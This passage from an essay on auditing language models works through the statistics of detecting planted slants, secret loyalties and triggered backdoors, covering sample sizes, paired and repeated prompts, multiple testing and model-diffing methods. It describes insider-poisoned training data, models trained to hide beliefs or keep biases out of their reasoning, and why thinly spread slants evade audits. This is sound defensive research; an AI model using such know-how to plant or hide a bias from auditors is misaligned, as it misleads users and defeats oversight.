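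Misfires reduce the number of conversations an auditor has to read. In the earlier example of a trigger aimed at finance directors, a million conversations contained 7 hits and about 100 misfires. If the behaviour appeared only in the hits, an auditor would need to read about 430,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Because it also appears in the misfires, 28,000 are enough.

### How scope dilutes a slant

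A slant confined to one topic has a similar sampling problem. Suppose a model recommends Company A in 60% of accounting software comparisons instead of 50%, but only 1% of its answers are such comparisons. An auditor who asks for these comparisons directly needs about 390 answers per model to detect the slant. An auditor who samples ordinary traffic at random needs many more, and the number depends on how they score the other 99% of answers.

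| How the auditor samples and scores | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| On-topic questions only | 390 |
| Random answers: +1 for Company A, −1 for its rival, 0 off topic | 39,000 |
| Random answers: 1 for Company A, 0 for everything else | 86,000 |
| Random answers, with off-topic scores as variable as on-topic ones | 3.9 million |

The second row is the number of random answers needed to collect 390 relevant ones. Off-topic answers don't affect the score, so they waste the auditor's time without adding noise.

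In the third row, the auditor counts recommendations of Company A, which rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of all answers. This method needs more than twice as many answers because the number of software comparisons also varies from sample to sample. One sample may contain more recommendations of Company A only because more people asked for a comparison.

In the last row, every answer gets a score, such as a rating of how warmly it treats large companies, which also varies for unrelated reasons. A 10-point shift in 1% of answers moves the average by 0.1 points, and the auditor has to detect that change despite the variation across all the answers. If the same shift affects a tenth as many answers, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of ten in the second row.

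Web companies have the same difficulty when they test a change that affects only some of their users. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018), a paper from LinkedIn, compared analyses of affected users with analyses of all users. Including the unaffected users weakened the test, whether they scored zero or added variation of their own. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend analysing only the visitors who would have seen a difference, and give the example of a change to a checkout process that only 10% of visitors start.

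Finding the affected cases can itself take a lot of computation. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, tested a method at Amazon that checks only a sample of cases. A "trigger" is any case in which the old and new systems give different outputs. They ran both systems on the sample, used the results to estimate how strongly the change affected each product, and cut the standard error by 36%. By the square-root rule, getting the same reduction from more data would take about two and a half times as much. The method would not transfer directly to a language model, whose answers vary even when nobody has changed it. But an auditor who knows the suspected topic can get the same benefit by asking the model about it.

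Spreading the same influence more thinly over more answers makes it harder to detect, but dilution makes this advantage much smaller when the auditor samples at random. A 40-point shift on one answer in a thousand changes as many answers as a 2-point shift on one in fifty. With on-topic questions, the auditor needs about 25 answers per model to detect the first and 9,800 to detect the second. With random answers scored as in the table's second row, the auditor needs about 25,000 and 490,000.

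### What paired prompts save

An auditor can reduce the noise by giving both models the same prompts, or by giving one model each prompt twice with the company names swapped. Some prompts favour Company A for ordinary reasons, such as a user's budget, but in a paired comparison those reasons affect both answers and largely cancel out.

If Company A wins in both answers of a pair, or in neither, the pair contains no evidence about which version favours it more. Only discordant pairs, where the two answers differ, count. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares methods for answering questions about long videos, makes this the basis of its power calculation. If d is the share of discordant pairs, the number of pairs needed is approximately

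n = d(z_α/2 + z_β)² ÷ δ²

Detecting a 2-point slant takes about 3,900 pairs if 20% of them are discordant and about 980 if 5% are, compared with about 9,800 answers per model without pairing.

The saving depends on how consistently the model answers each prompt. If the model is equally likely to give either answer to every prompt, half the pairs will be discordant by chance and the formula gives 9,800 again. Parikh found that models repeated their most common brand choice 89% of the time, which suggests that about 20% of pairs would be discordant for simple brand questions. Prompts that a model always answers the same way add no noise, but they may not reveal a slight slant either.

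Paired tests have detected slight biases in ordinary models. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models job, loan and university applications in two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They found 52 biases, of 1.5 to 6 points, that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Each test used 766 to 2,500 pairs, and stopping early when the result was clear saved about a third of the queries.

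Pairing can make the evidence for a bias much stronger. In one of these tests, with 1,490 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 6 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. A confidence interval calculated without the pairing runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, which is fairly strong evidence of a bias. In the paired test, the probability that chance alone would produce such a result is less than one in a trillion.

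Arcuschin and colleagues also calculated their method's minimum detectable effect. At a 5% significance level and with 20% of pairs discordant, it was 4.4 points for 800 pairs and 3.1 points for 1,600. Their actual thresholds were stricter because they tested many attributes, so they probably found some of the smallest biases by luck and missed others of similar size.

An auditor who tests a few dozen pairs of requests can detect only large biases. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness audits, uses 50 pairs to test whether a model refuses requests about one group more often than matched requests about another. If 9 of those pairs are discordant, meaning that the model refuses just one of the two requests, about 91% of those refusals must concern the same group for the test to reach 80% power. To detect a three-to-one imbalance, the test needs about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the set.

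### What repeated answers save

An auditor with a limited supply of prompts can ask each one several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, separates the two kinds of noise involved:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of questions, and ω² measures how much the real difference between models A and B varies from question to question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of each model's answers to a fixed question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers collected per question. Averaging more answers per question reduces the effect of this randomness but leaves ω² unchanged.

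In Miller's example of a 198-question test, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses 1/9 for ω², although its stated assumptions imply 1/12. With 1/12, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Even unlimited answers per question would only reduce it to 5.7 points, because the questions are a small sample.

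Repeating questions reduces the number of questions an auditor needs, but not the number of answers. Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would give a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points. Repeats are therefore most useful when good questions are hard to write, or when the slant is much the same on every question, so that ω² is close to zero.

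Some evidence suggests that ω² is often small for closely related models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and usually found more noise from randomness in the answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and combining them reduced it to 2 to 4 points.

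The effect was larger for two models trained from the same starting point. On a test of software repairs, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from randomness in the answers. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would let a tester detect effects about a quarter as large. A suspect model and the model it came from are related in the same way, so an auditor comparing them might see a similar gain. But all of these measurements concern whether answers were correct, and recommendations may not behave the same way.

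To test whether two models behave differently on a fixed list of prompts, an auditor only needs to repeat those prompts enough times, because the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. But to estimate how large the slant is across everything users ask about accounting software, the auditor needs a broad sample of prompts.

### What similar prompts cost

All the sample sizes so far assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. But an auditor who needs thousands of prompts will often write a few templates and vary the names, budgets and industries. Answers to prompts from one template tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth variation adds much less information than the first.

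The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is zero, the prompts are independent and sharing a template doesn't raise the number of samples needed. If ρ is 1, each template counts as a single observation, however many variations it has.

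Even a small correlation between answers from the same template can greatly increase the number of answers an auditor needs. Kaur gives a design effect of 1.9 for 10 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1, and 3.4 for 25 prompts per template. These raise the number of answers needed for a 2-point slant from 9,800 to about 18,600 and 33,000. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with students taught in groups, reports that most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, with 25 prompts per template, the auditor would need about 57,000 answers per model.

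In tests of language models, the effect of grouped questions on the standard error varies widely. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored these groups, a design effect of about 9. On another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster, and counting them as independent is a common way to overstate the evidence. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit computer code, ran each task 13 times. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. At the upper end, 13 runs of a task provided hardly more evidence than one. These design effects are for paired differences, so pairing does not necessarily remove the problem. The study had at most 36 tasks, and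 the minimum detectable effect for one comparison was 34.9 points, so it could neither confirm nor rule out an apparent effect of 27.6 points.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If one variation of a template fails to bring out a behaviour, the others are more likely to fail too, so finding no cases is weaker evidence than it would be with the same number of independent prompts. As a rough approximation, a design effect of 3.4 raises the number of answers needed to detect a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% from 3,000 to about 10,000.

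The best remedy is to write more templates and generate fewer prompts from each. With a correlation of 0.1 and two prompts per template, the design effect is 1.1, and the auditor can detect the 2-point slant with about 10,800 answers per model. But the auditor would have to write about 5,400 different templates for questions about accounting software.

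## Searching when the direction of the slant is unknown

The sample sizes so far apply only if the auditor already suspects Company A and knows to ask about accounting software. Usually the auditor won't know either. A slant could favour any company, country or cause, on any subject that users raise, and an auditor who counts the wrong thing will miss it however many answers they collect.

### Testing a list of candidates

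One approach is to list every direction worth suspecting and test each one. But with 1,000 tests at the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, an unbiased model would set off about 50 alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 tests then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to at most 5%.

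The stricter rate raises the threshold for reporting a difference from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. With the usual 0.84 added for 80% power, the true shift has to be 4.90 standard errors instead of 2.80. The number of answers needed grows with the square of that figure, so it roughly triples. For a 2-point slant around 50%, the auditor needs 30,000 answers per model in each direction instead of 9,800.

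| Directions tested | Answers per direction, per model | Total per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 16,600 | 166,000 |
| 100 | 23,400 | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 100,000 | 43,000 | 4.3 billion |

The correction itself requires few extra answers. The total grows mainly because different topics need separate prompts, since answers about accounting software contain no evidence about soft drinks or sanctions. Directions within one topic can share prompts. If every answer names one of ten software vendors, the same answers can be used to test all ten, and detecting the same 2-point shift in 1,000 directions spread over 100 topics takes at most 3 million answers.

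Testing in two rounds also reduces the number of answers needed. The auditor could first test all 1,000 directions without correcting for the number of tests, using 13,100 answers per direction for 90% power. About 50 false alarms would remain along with the real slant. Retesting those 51 directions on fresh answers, this time with a correction for 51 tests, takes another 26,000 answers per direction. The total is about 14.5 million answers, half as many as a single round needs, with about the same chance of finding the slant.

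An auditor who can tolerate some false leads may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported directions that are false. Each test's p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 5% × k/N. It then reports every direction up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. The threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as under Bonferroni, so the procedure helps little if only one direction is slanted, but it helps more when a bias has leaked into many topics.

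A language model can suggest which attributes to test. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose paired tests found biases in hiring and lending decisions, showed a model 30 of the applications for each task, but none of the decisions, and asked which attributes might sway a decision. They discarded 42% of its suggestions in a quality check because the edited applications differed in more than the intended attribute. They then tested the rest in stages with a Bonferroni correction, and dropped a candidate once its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%.

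The search found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish-speaking applicants for a software engineering job whose description mentioned no language preference. Earlier manual work on the same applications had not covered this bias. In a separate check, the experimenters instructed a model to apply biases and keep them out of its written reasoning, and the method detected 34 of 40. However, an explicit instruction probably produces a much larger shift than two points. The method also can't find a bias that the list-writing model never proposed.

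### Plausible beneficiaries

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that when the manipulation serves somebody's interests, auditors can realistically hope to draw up a list that contains the right answer. A backdoor's trigger can be almost any string or pattern, but anyone making a model loyal would choose from a limited number of governments, large companies, powerful individuals, terrorist groups and AI developers. Auditors can start with those most able to carry out such an attack.

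The argument also applies to slants, but a list of beneficiaries is much shorter than a list of directions. A government might want answers that favour it on sanctions, a border dispute, its exporters or its critics. With 200 beneficiaries and 50 topics for each, there are 10,000 directions, and testing them all for a 2-point slant takes about 365 million answers per model. According to the same essay, each candidate still takes a lot of work to check, because the auditor has to probe many contexts and separate favouritism from noise. A list of powerful actors would also miss Company A, a middling accounting software firm, even though an insider who owns shares in it has a motive to slant the model in its favour.

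Lamerton and Roger's fixed prompts exposed nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, which gives some support to starting with names. When they also supplied the kind of conversation that triggered the behaviour, 18% of one model's replies showed the loyalty. When they substituted other politicians' names, 4% to 8% still did, so an auditor who tests one name needs to test others for comparison.

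A failed search is also stronger evidence against some candidate biases than against others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditing agent tried to identify the biases that experimenters had planted in 163 medical models. It succeeded most often with racial bias, less often with gender bias and least often with age bias.

### Testing for any difference at all

An omnibus test does not need the list because it only checks whether two models' answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed one in *Model Equality Testing* for people who use an open model through a company's servers and want to know whether the company is running the model it advertises.

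The tester first picks a set of prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 short excerpts of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The tester then collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and the same number from the suspect copy.

Next, the tester needs a kernel, which measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. For example, if each word is one token, "The service is good" and "The service was good" match in three positions.

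The test combines these similarities into a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here k is the kernel and E means the average. The answers y and y′ come from the trusted model, and z and z′ from the suspect one. If the models are the same, answers from different models resemble each other as much as answers from one model do, and the MMD is zero. If the models differ, the last term shrinks and the MMD rises.

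Even if the two models are identical, the MMD computed from samples will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. They can find out by repeatedly drawing both sets of answers from the trusted model, or by repeatedly pooling the two original sets and splitting them at random, and computing the MMD each time. If few of these values are as large as the observed one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

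With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for models compressed to save memory or whose output carried a statistical watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published model. Each test cost less than a dollar.

The test also detected retraining on unrelated material more than half the time when it compared a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia text before and after one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code. An auditor can therefore learn that somebody has altered a model without guessing what the changes were about.

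But almost any alteration to a model produces a positive result on this test. Compression, software changes and honest updates all change the distribution of answers, and the test does not distinguish them from a slant. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 was, but that is no evidence that the company had slanted the model's opinions. If the supplier admits to updating the model, the auditor already knows that the versions differ and learns nothing from a test that confirms it.

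A slight slant may also go undetected. Suppose two models each answer with a single word, either Company A or its rival. The first picks Company A 50% of the time and the second 52%, and the kernel is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the first model match 50% of the time, as do answers from different models. Two answers from the second match 0.52² + 0.48², or 50.08%, of the time. The MMD is then 0.5 + 0.5008 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.0008. A 20-point slant would give 0.08, a hundred times as much. In longer answers, random variation in wording makes such a small difference even harder to detect. Even if an auditor used all 250 answers per model on comparisons of accounting software and simply counted recommendations, the smallest shift they could reliably detect would be about 12.5 points.

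A different kernel can make the test more sensitive to a slant. Gao and colleagues mention one based on whether an answer passes an automatic check. If the check is whether the answer recommends Company A, the MMD becomes the squared difference between the two recommendation rates. This is the ordinary test for a known direction, so the auditor has to know what to check.

Some kernels are "universal", meaning that with enough answers they reveal any difference, but they perform poorly with small samples. The simplest one detects only exact matches between answers, and a few hundred long answers may not contain any duplicates.

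### Hypotheses from the models' answers

An auditor can also read some of both models' answers, guess how they differ and test the guess. The test needs fresh answers, because anyone who searches a sample for its most striking pattern will find one, even in noise. With fresh answers, the auditor has to correct only for the hypotheses they test, however many they considered. One good guess about Company A would bring the number of answers needed per model back down from 30 million to 9,800.

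*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. The method groups prompts by subject and gives them to both models. For each subject, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference. Another language model then scores how well new answers fit this description, without being told which model wrote them. The method keeps a description if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

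In one test, the experimenters gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method identified the persona in every run. It also found changes that a standard test had missed. Editing ten facts in a model hardly changes its yes-or-no answers to a personality questionnaire, but Pope and colleagues found that the edited model's longer answers tended to digress to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places.

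The results depended heavily on the prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found no differences in answers to the personality prompts, but it found about ten confirmed differences when the model was asked to complete sentences about people and other subjects. These were mostly vaguer or less accurate answers.

These were fairly large effects. Pope and colleagues measure a difference by how often the scoring model ranks a random answer from one model above a random answer from the other, where 50% is chance. The weakest differences that passed scored about 57%. For a simple choice between two companies, 57% corresponds to a 14-point shift, while a 2-point slant would score 51%. The guessing step is even less sensitive. In 20 answers from each model, a 2-point slant adds 0.4 recommendations of Company A on average, while the difference between the two counts typically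 varies by about three by chance.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods for finding differences between models, using 1,000 requests from real users. In one, a language model summarised the differences between answers. The other used a tool that breaks text into thousands of recognisable features and counted which features had become more common. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This behaviour was rare but strong, as it was relevant in only 3.4% of new cases but always identified the altered model in those cases.

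Neither method discovered that experimenters had trained a second model to assume its user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 requests could have brought out this assumption, and even those rarely did. Both methods instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. They could miss a slant toward Company A in the same way, because an ordinary sample of requests contains few comparisons of accounting software. The methods can also miss obvious differences. The feature-counting method did not report that the financial-advice model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

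Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can search more widely. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) separated the internal activity of two models into features they share and features found in only one of them. Without looking specifically for politics, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, a Chinese model, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. Changing the strength of these features changed the models' answers as expected. Their method finds more of the real differences than earlier versions did, but it usually also reports more false ones.

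Other methods compare the scores that two models assign to the same text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) found differences as fine as the word "were" in "if you were". *Diff Mining* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that experimenters had given 52 false beliefs about how AI graders mark answers, and then trained to hide them. The method picked out "chocolate", and one of the beliefs was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The auditor still has to find out what such a word means and how large the effect is.

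### Hypotheses from the training data

An auditor working for the developer may have the model's training data. Reading it may not reveal a bias, because subliminal learning can pass on a preference even after filters have removed every explicit reference to its subject. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, recovered the subject of such a preference by averaging over the whole dataset.

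One method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, averages the differences across all prompts, and finds the words whose embeddings are closest to that average. For a dataset with a hidden preference for Catholicism, the closest words included "spirituality" and "religion". For one favouring the United Kingdom, they included "telly" and "bloke".

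Jürß and Liò counted the method as successful when at least one of the 20 nearest terms was related to the bias. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for guessing. The score was 0.83 when they subtracted answers from an unbiased version of the model that had written the data. The method recognised 97% of the biases in this setting, and wrongly matched a dataset to some other bias in 7% of cases. When they used different models for the comparison, the score fell to 0.46 and the method recognised only 57% of the biases.

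The method usually identifies the general subject, but it confused Ronald Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom. It also doesn't show whether the data favours or opposes its subject. Every answer in these datasets came from a biased model, and each dataset had only one bias. If an insider had mixed a small amount of such data into a large clean set, the average would move much less. Still, "something to do with accounting" would be a useful hint to someone with 10,000 directions to check.

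### Few strong signals or many weak ones

Averaging worked on those datasets because every answer was slightly biased, but too slightly to notice in a single answer. Finding a few blatantly biased answers among thousands of clean ones would require a different method, because they would barely change the average.

Statisticians have studied a general form of this contrast. Suppose an auditor runs N tests and divides each observed gap by its standard error. If nothing is wrong, the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If something is wrong, a fraction ε of them scatter around a higher value, μ. The auditor does not know which scores are shifted and only wants to find out whether any are.

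With 10,000 tests, a shift of 0.03 in every score raises their sum by 300. Chance typically moves the sum by 100, so the shift is clear, although no single score looks unusual. If instead only 10 of the scores shift, but by 5 each, the sum rises by 50, which chance alone could easily produce. But the highest scores almost certainly exceed 4.4, the Bonferroni threshold for this many tests.

The better method depends on how many of the N tests are affected. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) show in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that methods that add up all the evidence are close to the best possible when more than about √N tests are affected (the dense case). Looking only at the highest score is best when affected tests are very rare. Both methods can fail in a range between these two cases.

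Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed a method for this middle range. They took the name "higher criticism" from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level t up to some limit and take the largest result:

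HC = max over t of √N (F(t) − t) ÷ √(t(1 − t))

F(t) is the share of tests significant at level t. Tukey's psychologist would score −0.43 at the 5% level. A score of 2 or more at a single level suggests a real effect somewhere, but the threshold must be higher if the score is the maximum over many levels.

In one simulation, 1,000 out of a million scores shifted by about 2. The Bonferroni test would detect the shift only about 40% of the time, and a test of the average about 65% of the time. Chance alone puts about 233 scores above 3.5, give or take 15, and the shifted scores add about 72. Higher criticism detects this excess, and in 100 repetitions it did well at distinguishing data sets with shifted scores from those without.

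No method can detect signals that are too rare and too weak. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out where this limit lies for large N. Write the affected fraction as ε = N^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r ln N), so that a larger β means rarer signals and a larger r means stronger ones. Detection is possible only if r exceeds

β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾

(1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

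Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this limit, and the auditor doesn't need to know β or r to use it. The highest-score test needs r to exceed the second expression whatever the value of β, so it misses some detectable signals when β is below ¾. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same weakness. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that higher criticism is also optimal in the dense case.

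*Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts the method to counts. An auditor could use it to compare how often two models mention each of thousands of companies. It might show that some names had become more common without showing which ones, because a signal can be strong enough to detect but too weak to locate. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes such evidence as substantial in total but diffuse, and gives the example of diseases that involve many genes, each with a small effect.

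A triggered behaviour strongly changes a few of a model's answers (the sparse, strong case), so an auditor should look for the strangest answers. A slant slightly changes many answers (the dense, weak case), so the auditor has to average them. But a slant confined to one topic is sparse among topics, so the auditor has to average the answers within each topic and then look for the topic with the most extreme average. The Bonferroni test does this, and it needs 30 million answers for 1,000 topics.

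A slant that leaks is much easier to find. If the 0.2-point preference for large, established suppliers from the earlier example appears on all 1,000 topics, an auditor who adds it up across topics can detect it with about 980 answers per topic, or 980,000 per model. That is about a thirtieth of the number needed to find the slant itself.

Adding up the scores works only if the auditor knows which direction of shift to expect on each topic. If the leak pushes some topics one way and some the other, the shifts cancel out. The auditor can square the scores before adding them so that shifts in either direction count, but this makes weak signals much harder to detect. In the example with 10,000 tests, each score would have to shift by about 0.2 instead of 0.03 to stand out as clearly, which takes nearly 50 times as many answers. With 980 answers on each of the 1,000 topics, the squared scores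 would show almost no sign of the leak.

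## What to compare the suspect model with

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor has an untouched copy of the model, which recommends Company A exactly half the time. Few auditors have such a copy, so most must choose another baseline. Whether the suspect model's answers look slanted can depend on which baseline they choose.

### An earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions checkpoints from various points in training. An auditor who suspects that an insider tampered with the preference data can compare the last checkpoint before that stage with the first one after it. Both share any preferences that came from their common pre-training text, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the suspected stage.

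Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a training stage misses a slant that an insider planted earlier, because both checkpoints have it. It also picks up every innocent change from that stage, and ordinary updates often change how a model handles politics. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did so at nearly twice the rate of Sonnet 4.6.

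An auditor who compares a suspect model with its predecessor could easily mistake increased caution for planted prejudice. The Sonnet 5 card reports a test of social stereotypes that asks questions about, say, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old. The bias score is positive if the model's errors lean toward stereotypes and negative if they lean away. On questions with enough context to settle the answer, the score went from −0.67% for Sonnet 4.6 to +1.93% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the change to caution. Sonnet 5 often answered "cannot be determined" even when the context gave the answer, which cut accuracy from 88.1% to 72.4%, and it did so slightly more often when the right answer went against a stereotype.

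Politics is the more obvious explanation for a difference between two Chinese models. The China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 model gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, did so for only 30%. These percentages alone show no more about intent than the Sonnet scores do. The project's evidence of state influence is the wording of a later version's evasive answers, which usually read like statements from Party representatives.

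Further training can also reverse a bias. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate it, answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. An auditor using the original as a baseline would find a large political shift toward accuracy in the distilled model.

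Even with the right checkpoint, the auditor has to keep everything else the same. A product's answers also depend on its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and developers change them without retraining the model. Published scores for the old model are a poor substitute for testing it again. Anthropic notes that scores for its older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it has since updated the evaluation.

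### A clean retraining

If the auditor can repeat the suspected stage from the same starting checkpoint with data they trust, the retrained model and the suspect model will both show the ordinary effects of that stage. For example, if every version of the training makes the model more cautious, both models will be more cautious, and the comparison won't count that as a difference. The remaining differences should come from the suspect data, so this baseline is the closest to a control group in an experiment.

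Retraining the model without the suspect data requires the developer's training software, a lot of computing power and a trusted dataset that does the same job as the original. The dataset is the hardest to get. If the suspect data contained most of the model's examples of business advice, leaving it out will change the model's advice even if nobody tampered with the data. Replacing only the suspect batch reduces this problem, but the auditor has to know which batch to suspect.

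Trusted data can itself shift a model, as the ordinary preference data did in Parikh's study and the supposedly balanced economics answers did in the study by Graham and colleagues. A 2-point gap between the suspect model and the retrained one could therefore mean that the trusted data moved the retrained model away from Company A. If the insider had slanted an AI model that wrote or graded the trusted data, the retrained model could acquire the same slant, and the comparison would not reveal it. Models retrained on clean data also differ from one another by chance, so a single one is not an exact reference point.

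### Other developers' models

Outsiders without checkpoints or training data can compare the suspect model with its competitors. The comparison shows what is unusual about one model, and it works well when the difference is large.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took this approach in September 2025, when it tested three DeepSeek models alongside three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 on one dataset of 5% for answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

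CAISI later used an expanded set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed on average with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an auditor testing only in English would have missed most of the bias. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions changed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so it does not show whether DeepSeek's political answers have changed.

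The American models in such a comparison are not a neutral reference. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A Chinese model would probably stand out more beside a model not trained on this material.

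Comparing the suspect model with other developers' models cannot reveal a bias that all of them share, and many biases are shared. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They phrased each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way and combined these with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts. They then used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models current in late 2024, collecting five answers per prompt.

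When issues were phrased neutrally, each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. Its usual stance was neutral on 69 of those and either for or against on the other 111. It almost always wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, for example, although Americans are divided on both.

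The other models had very similar biases. Röttger and colleagues measured the distance between the stances of each pair of models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most dissimilar pair averaged only 0.02. The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable to China than the rest.

However, two models that score as similar on this scale can still differ by far more than a slight slant. If one model favours Company A in 50% of its answers and another in 67%, the distance between them is also about 0.02. A 2-percentage-point slant would produce a distance of about 0.0003. Differences between developers can easily hide a slant of that size, so a 2-point departure from competing models is not unusual.

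### The same model with the names swapped

An auditor can test for bias without a second model by swapping the company names in a prompt, so that each name is attached to each offer in turn. Any preference that follows the name must come from what the model has learned about that name.

But models with no known tampering also prefer some names to others. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions covered sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in the Italian market. They asked each question with and without web search, and with and without a short description of the buyer, ten times per combination, for 19,200 answers in total. They then compared how often the models mentioned 1,176 brands with how often Italians searched for those brands on Google.

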